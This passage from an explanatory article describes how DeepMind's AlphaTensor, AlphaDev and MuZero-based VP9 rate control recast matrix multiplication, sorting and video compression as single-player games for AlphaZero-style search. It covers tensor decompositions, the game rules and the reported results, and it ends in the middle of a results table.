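# Matrix multiplication, sorting and video compression as games for AlphaZero-style search

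## What does it mean to treat an engineering problem as a game?

In 2022 and 2023 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published three systems that work on engineering problems by playing them as single-player games. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, February 2022) describes a game-playing program trained to choose how heavily to compress each frame of a video in VP9, a format that YouTube uses. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, October 2022) presents AlphaTensor, which plays a game called TensorGame to look for ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, with fewer multiplications than the known methods need. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, June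 2023) presents AlphaDev, which plays a game called AssemblyGame to build short sorting programs out of individual processor instructions. All three systems descend from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

Treating an engineering problem as a game means specifying what the player sees, which moves it may make, how a play is scored, when it ends and what is not allowed. This specification is called the game formulation. Once it exists, a general-purpose learning program can start playing, whether the subject is chess or video encoding.

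### A puzzle with three coins

Suppose a country has only three kinds of coin, worth 1, 6 and 10, and a cashier must pay out exactly 12 with as few coins as possible. The *state* is the amount still to pay, so the puzzle starts in state 12. An *action*, or move, is handing over one coin worth no more than that amount. Each move earns a *reward* of −1, and play stops when the state reaches zero. One complete play is an *episode*, and the sum of its rewards is its *return*. Paying 10, 1 and 1 gives a return of −3, while paying 6 and 6 gives −2, the best possible. The code that calculates these numbers is the *scorer*.

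Even in this small puzzle, the 10 is the wrong first coin, although it looks like the best because it clears most of the debt. A player that judges each move by its immediate effect will choose it every time, but one that looks two moves ahead will avoid the mistake.

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain it in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, where a robot in a maze gets −1 for every step before it escapes, much like the cashier. They propose that any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour can be reduced to three signals: states, actions and rewards. They acknowledge that this may not be a useful way to represent every such problem.

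They also give two pieces of advice about the reward. First, it should express what people want done and leave open how to do it. If a chess program earns points for taking pieces, it may learn to take pieces and lose the game. Captures would then be a *proxy score*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. Second, the reward should be computed outside the player, where the player can't change it at will, because the reward defines the task.

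### How AlphaZero learns

It is possible to list every way of paying out 12, but there are too many possible games of chess to list. Silver, Hubert and colleagues dealt with this in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) by combining a neural network that makes fast guesses with a search that checks them.

The network takes a state and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with a single number that estimates how the game will turn out from there. People usually speak of a *policy network* and a *value network*, although AlphaZero uses one network for both. Its parameters start out random, so its first predictions are useless.

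The search is *Monte Carlo tree search*, or MCTS. Before each real move the program plays out many imaginary lines from the current state. At every state along a line, it picks the move *a* with the highest value of a formula which, slightly simplified, reads:

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average result so far of the lines that took move *a* in state *s*. P(s, a) is the policy network's probability for that move. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N(s) is the total number of tries from that state, and c sets the weight of the second term. A move scores high if its average result is good, or if the policy network gives it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it. The second term shrinks each time the move is tried. When a line reaches a state that is new to the search, the program uses the value network's estimate instead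 of playing to the end, and updates the averages for every move along the line.

In the change-making example, suppose a half-trained network gives the 10 a probability of 0.6, the 6 a probability of 0.3 and the 1 a probability of 0.1. Early lines try the 10, reach state 2 and score −3, because one coin has been used and two more are needed. A line through the 6 reaches state 6 and scores −2. The search then tries mostly the 6, and after a hundred lines the visit counts might be 90 for the 6, 8 for the 10 and 2 for the 1. The program chooses its real move from these counts and uses the network's initial probabilities only to guide the search.

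Learning happens when the games are over, and the same counts do half the work. Turned into proportions, they become the training target for the policy, so training pushes the network's 0.3 for the 6 up towards 0.9. The finished game supplies the target for the value. If the cashier did pay with two coins, the estimate for state 12 ought to have been −2, and training moves it that way. Silver and colleagues write both corrections as one quantity for the training to minimise:

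(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result, v is the predicted result, π holds the search's visit proportions, and p holds the network's probabilities. The last term (with a different constant c) discourages large network weights. The improved network then guides the next round of games. The loop works because the search starts from the network's predictions and generally improves on them, which gives the network better targets to train on.

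With this procedure and no chess knowledge beyond the rules, AlphaZero lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The procedure is general, but each new game formulation needs its own trained player. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

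### What MuZero changes

AlphaZero's search needs the result of each move it considers. For the cashier, subtraction gives the answer. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three uses of the exact rules in AlphaZero's search: producing the next state, determining which moves are legal, and detecting the end of the game. The paper introduces MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches without using the rules for any of these.

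In their place, MuZero has a *learned dynamics model*. One part of the network turns the current observation into an internal summary, which is a list of numbers. The dynamics model uses that summary and a possible move to predict the next summary and the reward. The search runs on these predicted summaries and uses the real game only at the starting point, for the observation and the legal moves. To train the model, Schrittwieser and colleagues rolled it forward five steps at a time along games the program had played, and corrected its predictions of reward, policy and value. The summary need not look like a board or contain enough information to reconstruct one. A MuZero cashier would have no concept of subtraction, but it would have learned from experience that paying a 6 out of 12 leads to a state worth about −1.

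MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a then-record score across 57 Atari games. In Go, its learned model still gave good results when searches were up to a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, more search stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the model was less accurate there.

For video compression, the difference determines whether the method is practical. A video encoder has no short rulebook, and the sure way to find out what a compression setting does to a frame is to encode the frame. Thomas Hubert, one of MuZero's designers, told IEEE Spectrum that the video work could not have been done with AlphaZero, and Julian Schrittwieser added that it would have taken too much computation. Mandhane and colleagues run 200 simulations for each choice during training, so a search with the exact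 rules could require up to 200 trial encodings to choose the setting for one frame. AlphaTensor's moves take much less computation, since each one subtracts one array of numbers from another, and AlphaTensor and AlphaDev both extend AlphaZero.

### Playing without an opponent

A program that learns chess by playing against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, which engineering problems don't provide. Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Ranked Reward* why such an opponent helps. The program would win with any moves against a much weaker opponent and lose with any moves against a much stronger one, so in neither case would the result show which moves to change. In a single-player game, the program gets only a number. A return of −3 for paying out 12, for example, is one coin worse than the best possible, but the number alone doesn't show this to someone who doesn't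 know the best answer. In the problems worth attacking, nobody knows it. Fawzi and colleagues note that the best possible method is still unknown even for multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices.

Laterre and colleagues had a program that packed boxes into the smallest possible bin compete against its own last 250 scores. In one version, a new game counted as a win (+1) if it beat the 75th percentile of those scores and a loss (−1) if it fell below. A tie became a win or a loss at random, so that the program could not earn steady rewards by repeating the same score. On problems with ten boxes, the program learned faster and better this way than from the raw score, at all three percentiles they tried. The VP9 system uses a similar idea, comparing each encoding with the program's past results on the same video. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev use absolute scores, and their success is measured against the best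 previously known method.

The search also needs some adjustment. Chess results range from a loss to a win, but the score of a single-player game can be any size, and a large enough Q would outweigh the other term in the search formula. MuZero avoids this by rescaling Q to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found so far in the current search.

A less obvious change is that only the best game counts. A chess program has to play well every time, but an engineer who wants a faster sorting routine needs to find it only once and can then discard the program that found it. For example, one cashier might always pay out 12 with three coins, while another nearly always counts out twelve 1s but one time in a thousand pays with two 6s. The first uses far fewer coins on average, but only the second has found the two-coin solution.

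Ordinary reinforcement learning trains for the average, so it would favour the first cashier. *Deep symbolic regression* (2019), a paper on finding formulas that fit data, calls this mismatch the "expectation problem" and proposes training for the best results at the expense of typical ones. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on one scientific problem at a time and accepts a very low average so long as the model beats the existing record once. It gives the example of a graphics-chip program whose best known running time is 2,000 microseconds. Cutting that to 1,900 might take a breakthrough, but a plain reward would barely distinguish the two times.

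AlphaTensor has the same preference built into its search. Its network predicts a distribution of possible returns from each state, and Fawzi and colleagues use a "risk-seeking" value that favours the better outcomes, where most systems would use the mean. They can do this because TensorGame has no element of chance, so a good sequence of moves, once found, works every time.

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev produce a formula or a piece of code that people can check line by line. In video compression, the product is the trained player itself, a neural network that keeps making decisions as new videos arrive, so it has to do well on videos it wasn't trained on. Mandhane and colleagues therefore tested theirs on 3,062 clips and found that it needed an average of 6.28% fewer bits than the standard VP9 controller for the same measured quality.

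### Two senses of "agent"

DeepMind's researchers call all three systems agents. In reinforcement learning the word implies very little. Sutton and Barto use it for whatever learns and makes the decisions, so a coin-paying program of a few dozen lines would qualify. In the debate about AI safety and governance, it means a system that chooses its actions for their effects on the world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, for instance, have in mind systems that "independently pursue a wide range of goals and tasks". The blog post *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* argues that using the word in the first sense encourages people to assume the second without evidence. It recommends calling any trained player a "policy" and keeping "agentic" for a system found to plan internally towards a goal that it represents.

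AlphaZero's descendants are an interesting case for AI safety because they plan. They look ahead, compare possible futures and choose the move that leads to the better one. Many people take this as a mark of an agent, and three of the seven definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect mention planning. Yet Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) uses the term "AI tools", and the systems do look like tools. An engineer supplies a matrix size or a video and gets back a method or a list of settings, and everything the system observes, tries, predicts and scores lies inside that one specified problem. Are these systems agents in very small worlds or tools that can plan, and how much does the answer depend on the people who wrote the game?

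## How does AlphaTensor turn matrix multiplication into a game?

Of the three games, AlphaTensor's has the shortest rules, and the smallest case is enough to explain them. Take two 2 × 2 matrices, A and B, and number the entries of each from left to right and top to bottom. The schoolbook rule gives the four entries of their product C:

c1 = a1b1 + a2b3  
c2 = a1b2 + a2b4  
c3 = a3b1 + a4b3  
c4 = a3b2 + a4b4

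This takes eight multiplications and four additions. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications:

m1 = (a1 + a4)(b1 + b4)  
m2 = (a3 + a4)b1  
m3 = a1(b2 − b4)  
m4 = a4(b3 − b1)  
m5 = (a1 + a2)b4  
m6 = (a3 − a1)(b1 + b2)  
m7 = (a2 − a4)(b3 + b4)

The entries of C are then c1 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7, c2 = m3 + m5, c3 = m2 + m4 and c4 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6. The unwanted products cancel when you multiply out the brackets.

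For single numbers this isn't useful, since it saves one multiplication but adds fourteen additions and subtractions. It becomes useful for larger matrices because the same lines hold when every a and b stands for a block of numbers. Suppose A and B are 1,024 × 1,024 and we cut each into four 512 × 512 blocks. Adding two blocks takes about 262,000 additions, while multiplying them by the schoolbook rule takes about 134 million multiplications, so avoiding one block product saves far more work than fourteen extra block additions create. We can then use the same method for each of the seven block products. After ten rounds the blocks are single numbers, and the whole calculation has used 7^10 multiplications (about 282 million), compared with 8^10 (about 1.07 billion) for the schoolbook rule.

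The same reasoning applies to any method that multiplies n × n matrices with R multiplications. If N = n^k, the method takes k rounds and uses R^k = N^(log_n R) multiplications. The total number of arithmetic operations for N × N matrices therefore grows as O(N^(log_n R)), where the O omits a constant factor. The exponent is 3 for the schoolbook rule and about 2.81 for Strassen's method. *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* (2026) states that a 3 × 3 method would need at most 21 multiplications to beat Strassen's exponent. The best known 3 × 3 method, which Laderman published in 1976, uses 23.

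A method for blocks must never swap the order of an a and a b in a product, because order matters when multiplying matrices. Fawzi and colleagues mention a 1968 method by Winograd that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers with 48 multiplications, but it relies on such swaps, so it doesn't work on blocks.

### The matrix multiplication tensor

The game's board is an array of numbers that mathematicians already used to represent the multiplication rule. For 2 × 2 matrices, it is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 cells, with positions along the three sides corresponding to the entries of A, B and C respectively. Cell (i, j, k) holds 1 if the product of a_i and b_j is a term in c_k, and 0 otherwise. Because c1 = a1b1 + a2b3, cells (1, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 1) hold ones. The other entries of C put ones in (1, 2, 2), (2, 4, 2), (3, 1, 3), (4, 3, 3), (3, 2, 4) and (4, 4, 4).

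Such an array is called a tensor, and this one is the *matrix multiplication tensor*. It has eight ones because the schoolbook rule has eight products, and it does not depend on the numbers in A and B. For n × n matrices, the cube has n² cells along each side and contains n³ ones.

The pieces of the game are *rank-one terms*. A rank-one term, written u ⊗ v ⊗ w, is a cube built from three lists of numbers, u, v and w, in which cell (i, j, k) holds u_i · v_j · w_k. Each term corresponds to one multiplication in an algorithm. The algorithm sums the entries of A weighted by u and the entries of B weighted by v, multiplies the two sums, and adds the result to the entries of C with the weights in w. Strassen's m1, for example, has u = v = w = (1, 0, 0, 1), so it multiplies a1 + a4 by b1 + b4 and adds the result to c1 and c4.

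If R of these terms add up to the matrix multiplication tensor, then R multiplications are enough. The derivation is short. By the definition of the tensor T, each c_k is the sum of T_ijk · a_i · b_j over all i and j. Replacing T with the sum of the R terms and regrouping gives

m_r = (u_1a_1 + u_2a_2 + …)(v_1b_1 + v_2b_2 + …), for r = 1, …, R  
c_k = w_k(1)m_1 + w_k(2)m_2 + … + w_k(R)m_R

where each m_r uses the u and v of its own term, and w_k(r) is the k-th weight in the w of term r. The only multiplications between entries of A and B are the R products m_r. The step also works in reverse, as Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F2*, point out, so looking for algorithms and looking for short sums are the same task. The smallest possible R is the *tensor rank*. For 2 × 2 matrices it is 7, since mathematicians proved in 1971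 that six multiplications cannot be enough.

### The rules of TensorGame

The starting state S_0 is the tensor for the multiplication in question. A move is a choice of three lists (u, v, w), whose entries must come from a fixed set of coefficients F. The program then subtracts the corresponding term:

S_t = S_(t−1) − u ⊗ v ⊗ w

Each move earns a reward of −1, and the game ends when every cell holds zero. A player that clears the cube in R moves gets a total reward of −R, and its list of moves is an algorithm with R multiplications.

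A weak player might never reach zero, so the main experiments also limit each game to 125 moves. That is the number of multiplications the schoolbook rule needs for 5 × 5 matrices, the largest size in training. A player that hits the limit gets an extra penalty, which is an upper bound on the rank of the tensor left in the cube. The rank is the number of further moves a perfect player would need, but finding it for a three-dimensional tensor is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in general. To get the bound, the scorer cuts the cube into flat slices, each an ordinary matrix, and adds up their matrix ranks, which a computer can find quickly. Any cube can be cleared slice by slice, so this sum can't be lower than the true rank, and a player can't improve its score by running out of moves on purpose.

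In the 2 × 2 game, a player using the schoolbook method removes the starting tensor's eight ones one at a time and gets a return of −8. Strassen's seven terms give −7, the best possible return. The starting tensor has four slices, one for each entry of C. Each slice has two ones in different rows and columns, so its rank is 2, and adding the four ranks gives an upper bound of 8 on the rank of the whole tensor. A player that used all 125 moves and ended with the starting tensor would therefore get −125 for the moves and −8 for the remaining tensor, or −133 in total.

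The opening moves of the two methods show why the game is hard. The first schoolbook move removes a one, and the bound falls from 8 to 7. The term for Strassen's m1 has ones in eight cells, but the tensor has ones in only two of them, (1, 1, 1) and (4, 4, 4). Subtracting the term clears those two and puts −1 in the other six, which were zero. The number of non-zero cells rises from 8 to 12 and the bound rises from 8 to 10, even though the tensor is now six moves from zero instead of seven. Whichever of the seven Strassen terms a player subtracts first, the tensor ends up with more non-zero cells. As in the cashier's problem with the 10 coin, a player has to look more than one move ahead to find the seven-move solution.

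### Why reaching zero is a proof

If subtracting R terms from the tensor leaves only zeros, the tensor equals the sum of those terms, and the derivation above turns that equality into an algorithm that is correct for every pair of matrices of that size. Anyone can check a result by repeating the subtractions from the list of moves, without testing the algorithm on example matrices or knowing anything about the network that found it.

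Every coefficient in TensorGame is exact from the start, which is an advantage over the numerical methods that researchers had mostly used on the problem. Those methods adjust the coefficients by small amounts and usually produce an approximate algorithm, which people then have to make exact.

The proof applies to exact arithmetic. Computers round their results, and some algorithms accumulate more rounding error than others with the same number of multiplications. Fawzi and colleagues calculated a stability factor (lower is better) for their 4 × 4 algorithms and got values from 136 to 1,046. Using Strassen's method twice gives 144. The reward did not include stability, so it did not steer the search toward the more stable algorithms.

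Finishing a game also doesn't prove that no shorter game exists. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 3 × 3 matrices with 23 multiplications, but for another four years nobody knew whether 22 was possible. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) proves that it is impossible with whole-number coefficients. The proof uses a very different kind of computer search, which lists about 75 million candidates for the first part of a 22-term solution and shows that none of them can be completed. The best possible return in AlphaTensor's 3 × 3 game is therefore −23. If fractions are allowed as coefficients, the minimum number of multiplications is still unknown and could be as low as 19.

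### How many moves there are

A move for n × n matrices consists of three lists of n² entries each. If every entry comes from a set F of |F| coefficients, there are |F|^(3n²) possible moves. With the coefficients −1, 0 and 1, the 3 × 3 game has 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, possible moves at every turn.

| Coefficients F | 2 × 2 | 3 × 3 | 4 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 4,096 | 134 million | 2.8 × 10^14 |
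| −1, 0, 1 | 531,441 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 8.0 × 10^22 |
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 244 million | 7.5 × 10^18 | 3.6 × 10^33 |

AlphaTensor used the bottom row for ordinary arithmetic and the top row for arithmetic modulo 2. *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) puts the difference between the largest of these numbers and Go at 30 orders of magnitude. The count includes some duplicate moves, which AlphaTensor merges before it searches. For example, changing the signs of both u and v gives the same term.

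The choice of F limits what the player can find. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that people have to choose the allowed coefficients in advance and may leave out one that an efficient algorithm needs. For instance, the 48-multiplication method for 4 × 4 matrices in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) works only where division by 2 is possible, and AlphaTensor's F contains no halves.

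### What AlphaTensor adds to AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for every legal move, which is impossible with 10^33 moves. AlphaTensor's network instead generates a move in pieces, each depending on the ones before it, much as a language model writes a sentence. When the search reaches a new state, it draws 32 moves from the network and considers only those. Each move's share of the draws replaces P(s, a) in the search formula. The search simulates 800 lines of play before each real move (200 early in training). Because the order of subtractions doesn't matter, different lines can reach the same cube, and the search pools their results when they do. For its risk-seeking value, AlphaTensor averages only the predicted returns above the 75th percentile.

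A random player almost never clears a large cube, so AlphaTensor could at first learn little from its own games. Breaking a tensor into rank-one terms is very hard, but adding terms together is trivial, so Fawzi and colleagues added up random terms to get tensors whose solutions they already knew. They made 5 million of these *synthetic demonstrations* and trained the network to reproduce the moves. The demonstrations made up 90% of the training data for the first 10,000 steps and 25% after that, when 70% came from AlphaTensor's recent games and 5% from its best ones. Practising on random tensors helped even though they lack the structure of the matrix multiplication tensor. Because the demonstrations were random, the training set contained no known multiplication algorithm, and AlphaTensor had to find Strassen's method for itself.

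AlphaTensor also played on many versions of each board. A matrix can be described by numbers other than its entries, for instance by storing a1 + a2 in place of a2, which is called a change of basis. The cube for the multiplication rule then looks different, but its rank is the same, and a solution in the new form converts easily into one for the original. The team generated 100,000 random changes of basis and used one of them in nearly every game. A player stuck on one version of the cube may succeed on another, and solving any one version is enough. Converting a solution back can also produce coefficients outside F, such as the −3 and −4 in some of AlphaTensor's 4 × 4 algorithms, which the player could not have chosen directly.

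Finally, AlphaTensor trained a single network on every product of an n × m matrix and an m × p matrix with n, m and p up to 5, so that what it learned on one size could help it with another. The program drew a size at random for each game and padded smaller cubes with zeros to 25 × 25 × 25 so that they all fitted the network. Training took about a week, with 64 cores of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs, chips for machine learning) updating the network while 1,600 copies of the player produced games. Fawzi and colleagues report that these additions made AlphaTensor substantially better than plain AlphaZero.

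### What it had found by October 2022

AlphaTensor matched or beat the best known number of multiplications for every size it trained on. These are the main results, with the two best-known older methods for comparison:

| Product | Schoolbook | Best before | AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 × 3 | 27 | 23 | 23 |
| 4 × 4, modulo 2 | 64 | 49 | 47 |
| 4 × 4, ordinary arithmetic | 64 | 49 | 49 |
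| 5 × 5, modulo 2 | 125 | 98 | 96 |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 5 | 60 | 48 | 47 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 | 80 | 64 | 63 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 100 | 80 | 76 |

The result that got the most attention was an algorithm that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2 using 47 multiplications. In arithmetic modulo 2, the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. The previous best for this arithmetic, 49, had stood since 1969 and comes from using Strassen's method twice, once on the blocks and once inside them (7 × 7). Applied recursively, the new algorithm has an exponent of about 2.778.

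The 47-multiplication algorithm does not carry over to ordinary numbers. Since −1 and 1 are the same modulo 2, the team checked whether giving some of the algorithm's ones a minus sign would make it work for ordinary numbers. Using a program for solving logical constraints, they proved that no choice of signs works for any of their 47-multiplication solutions. The record modulo 2 was still 47 in September 2026, according to Medley and colleagues, while the 5 × 5 record modulo 2 had fallen to 93.

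In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor did not get below 49 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices. The only 49-multiplication method known before was Strassen's algorithm applied twice. Fawzi and colleagues report that AlphaTensor found at least 14,235 others, none of which can be turned into another, or into Strassen's, by the known symmetries of the problem.

A small saving can add up when a larger method uses it several times. For example, Strassen's seven formulas can multiply a 5 × 8 matrix by an 8 × 10 matrix if the five rows of the first matrix are split into three and two. Four of the seven products are then 3 × 4 by 4 × 5, and the other three, which need only two rows, are 2 × 4 by 4 × 5. With the old figures of 48 and 33 multiplications for these two sizes, the total was 4 × 48 + 3 × 33 = 291. AlphaTensor reduced the 48 to 47, which lowers the total to 287. Combinations of this kind improved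 the best known figures for more than 70 sizes up to 12.

### A pattern that people finished

TensorGame works for any operation that multiplies entries of one input by entries of another and adds up the results. One example is multiplying an n × n *skew-symmetric* matrix, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal (a_ji = −a_ij), by a list of numbers b. Earlier methods needed about n² multiplications. AlphaTensor solved the problem for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the researchers looked for a pattern in its solutions. In many of them, every product used either a single entry of the matrix or a single entry of b.

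That was enough of a hint for a general method. For each pair i and j, compute

w_ij = a_ij(b_j − b_i)

Because of the mirrored signs, this one multiplication covers both a_ij · b_j and a_ji · b_i. For each i, the algorithm then multiplies b_i by the sum of column i of the matrix to get q_i. The i-th entry of the answer is the sum of all the w_ij for that i, minus q_i. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n values of q, which makes n(n + 1)/2 multiplications. The w's for all pairs add up to the same total as the q's, so one w can be found by subtraction, which saves a multiplication. This leaves (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, or 54 for n = 10, where the older methods needed around 100.

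Fawzi and colleagues proved that this works for every n. For large n it is essentially the best possible, since the matrix has n(n − 1)/2 independent entries. AlphaTensor itself produced solutions only for four small sizes. Its moves could not express a pattern that continues for larger n, and the operation doesn't break down into smaller copies of itself as ordinary matrix multiplication does, so people had to recognize the general algorithm and prove it.

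In another experiment, the researchers changed the game for circular convolution, a standard operation in signal processing, in arithmetic modulo 17. With 17 possible coefficients and lists of eight numbers, a player would face about 10^29 moves. The team split each move into three, so that the player chose u, then v, then w. This made the games three times as long but reduced each choice to about 7 billion options. The team also added small penalties for writing the same solution in a non-standard form. AlphaTensor found the discrete Fourier transform, the known optimal method, for lists of two, four and eight numbers.

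### Rewarding speed on a real chip

The number of multiplications is itself a proxy score. What engineers usually want is a short running time, which also depends on additions, memory and the way the chip schedules its work. So the team trained a version of AlphaTensor with a second reward. The state, the moves and the −1 per move stayed as they were, but a player that reached zero also received λ · b, where

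b = (running time of Strassen's method used twice) / (running time of the new algorithm) − γ

They set λ to 5 and γ to 0.8. An algorithm as fast as the baseline gets a reward of 5 × (1 − 0.8) = 1, and one that is 5% faster gets 1.25. Each multiplication subtracts 1 from the reward, so an algorithm with an extra multiplication would need to raise the ratio of running times by 0.2 to make up for it. The winning algorithms had 49 multiplications, like the baseline, but combined the blocks differently.

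The timings came from two chips, an Nvidia V100 graphics processor (GPU) and a second-generation TPU. This is the only version of TensorGame whose score depends on hardware. The test was to multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, each cut into 16 blocks. Whenever a game in the original basis ended with the zero tensor, the program sent the algorithm to a server that compiled and timed it.

The measurements were noisy at first, with repeated tests of a single algorithm on the GPU putting its advantage over the baseline anywhere from 4% to 11.6%, mainly because the chip changes its clock speed as it runs. Fawzi and colleagues then timed the baseline straight after each algorithm and recorded the ratio, and they repeated the test for the most promising algorithms on as many as 17 servers. Timing was also far too slow to do inside the search, so they trained an extra part of the network to predict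 the speed reward. This version of AlphaTensor therefore looks ahead partly using a learned prediction, as MuZero does. The network also needed all the earlier moves as input, because the cube shows only what is left to do, while the algorithm's speed also depends on the moves already made.

On the GPU, the resulting algorithm was 8.5% faster than the standard matrix multiplication routine, while Strassen's method applied twice was 4.3% faster. On the TPU, the figures were 10.3% and 6.6%. The gains held for larger matrices not used in training, and on the GPU they grew to 23.9% at size 20,480, compared with 21.3% for Strassen's method. The new algorithms perform more additions than Strassen's, but Fawzi and colleagues explain that the compiler can merge these with other steps, so they take less time than their number suggests. The timings exclude cutting the matrices into blocks and reassembling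 the result, on the grounds that a careful implementation could make these steps take almost no time.

When the team ran each algorithm on the other chip, its gain over the standard routine dropped to 2.8% in one direction and 4.4% in the other, which is no real improvement on Strassen's method. Matrix size also mattered. On the TPU, the algorithm from the game that tested matrices of size 8,192 was 11.2% faster than the standard routine at size 16,384, but a new game that tested the larger size produced one that was 13.5% faster.

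## How does AlphaDev turn sorting into a game?

Programs usually sort a long list by splitting it into smaller and larger values, then splitting each part again, and so on. Splitting tiny pieces wastes time, so the program sorts each one with a short routine written for exactly that many items. Libraries that work this way include libc++, the C++ standard library of the open-source compiler project LLVM. Its routines for three, four and five items are called sort 3, sort 4 and sort 5. Sorting one long list can run them thousands of times, and Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that computers worldwide call them trillions of times a day.

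In AssemblyGame, AlphaDev writes such a routine from nothing, one processor instruction at a time.

### Instructions and sorting networks

Programmers write in languages such as C++, and a compiler translates their code into *assembly instructions*, the elementary steps a processor carries out. The processor holds the values it is working on in a few slots called registers and exchanges them with the much larger memory. AlphaDev uses a small subset of the instructions for x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make. A *move* copies a value from one place to another. A *compare* sets a flag to show whether one value is less than, equal to or greater than another. A *conditional move* copies a value only if the flag has a particular setting. A *jump* makes the processor continue at another point in the program, and a conditional jump, or *branch*, does so only if the flag has a particular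 setting.

The best known routines for sorting a fixed number of items were *sorting networks*. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparators, each of which compares the values in two positions and swaps them if they are out of order. For three items in positions A, B and C, one network compares B with C, then A with C, then A with B. The first two comparators move the largest value to the last position, and the third puts the other two in order.

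If the two values are in registers X and Y, a comparator takes four instructions and a spare register T:

copy X into T  
compare X with Y  
if X was larger, copy Y into X  
if X was larger, copy T into Y

The first copy preserves X's old value for the fourth instruction, since the third may overwrite X. The routine also loads every item from memory and stores it again at the end, so a network with n items and k comparators takes 2n + 4k instructions. The best networks for three, four and five items have 3, 5 and 9 comparators, which gives 18, 28 and 46 instructions, the counts AlphaDev had to beat. None of these routines contains a branch, so the processor executes the same instructions in the same order for every input.

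### The rules of AssemblyGame

The state of the game is S_t = ⟨P_t, Z_t⟩, where P_t is the program so far and Z_t is the content of the registers and memory after running that program on a set of test inputs. Each move appends one legal instruction to the program, and the player cannot change earlier instructions. The game stops after a limited number of moves, and the player wins only if the program is both correct and fast.

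AlphaDev's network processes the two parts separately, using a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) for the list of instructions and a smaller network for the registers and memory. Without the registers and memory, the player would have to work out what its instructions had done so far, which would be like playing chess from a list of moves without seeing the board.

After each move, the scorer runs the program on all the test inputs and calculates the correctness reward by comparing the results with the correctly sorted lists. Daniel Mankowitz told The Next Web (2023) that the team penalised mistakes and rewarded AlphaDev for getting "more and more of these sequences" sorted correctly. An unfinished program can therefore receive some reward, although one wrong instruction can still ruin every result.

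The other part of the reward is for speed, and it comes in two versions. The simple version subtracts a penalty for every instruction, so shorter programs score higher. Length is a very good proxy for running time in branchless programs. In the supplement to their paper, Mankowitz and colleagues report correlations of 0.98 to 1.00 between the two for routines that sort three to seven items. For branching routines that accept *up to* three, four or five items, the correlations drop to 0.65, −0.02 and −0.68, so in the last group the longer programs tended to be faster.

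For programs with branches, the team therefore rewarded measured running time, or *latency*. A separate service ran each program on 10,000 random inputs and repeated the measurement until it had 1,000 results, using ten machines during training and 100 machines for the final comparison. The scorer used the fifth percentile, meaning that only one measurement in twenty was faster, because interference from other software mostly slows programs down.

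Six rules limit the moves:

1. The program must read memory locations in order.
2. It must start using registers in order.
3. It may not compare memory locations or make a conditional move into memory.
4. It may read each memory location once and write to it once.
5. It may not use a register that does not yet hold a value.
6. It may not make two comparisons in a row.

The third and fifth rules exclude instructions that Mankowitz and colleagues class as illegal. The others mostly keep the search from trying duplicate programs and pointless moves. For example, a program that uses register 1 and then register 2 does the same work as one that uses them in the opposite order, and a second comparison immediately after the first overwrites the flag. The rules can't have applied to every run, because one 17-instruction program in the supplement loads the same item twice and a 20-instruction one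 has two comparisons in a row.

AlphaDev's network predicts two values for each state, instead of one like AlphaZero's. One output, or *head*, predicts the correctness reward and the other predicts latency. The latency head learns from the measured times of programs. During the search, AlphaDev uses the latency head's predictions instead of timing programs, so it had to measure fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. With a single head for both quantities, it was substantially worse at finding fast programs. Training took at most two days on up to 16 TPU cores, while up to 512 copies of the player generated games.

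### The swap move

These are the lengths of AlphaDev's programs for a fixed number of items. The last three rows come from a modified version that used MuZero's learned model to speed up the search.

| Items | Comparators in the best network | Instructions for the network | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 17 |
| 4 | 5 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 9 | 46 | 42 |
| 6 | 12 | 60 | 57 |
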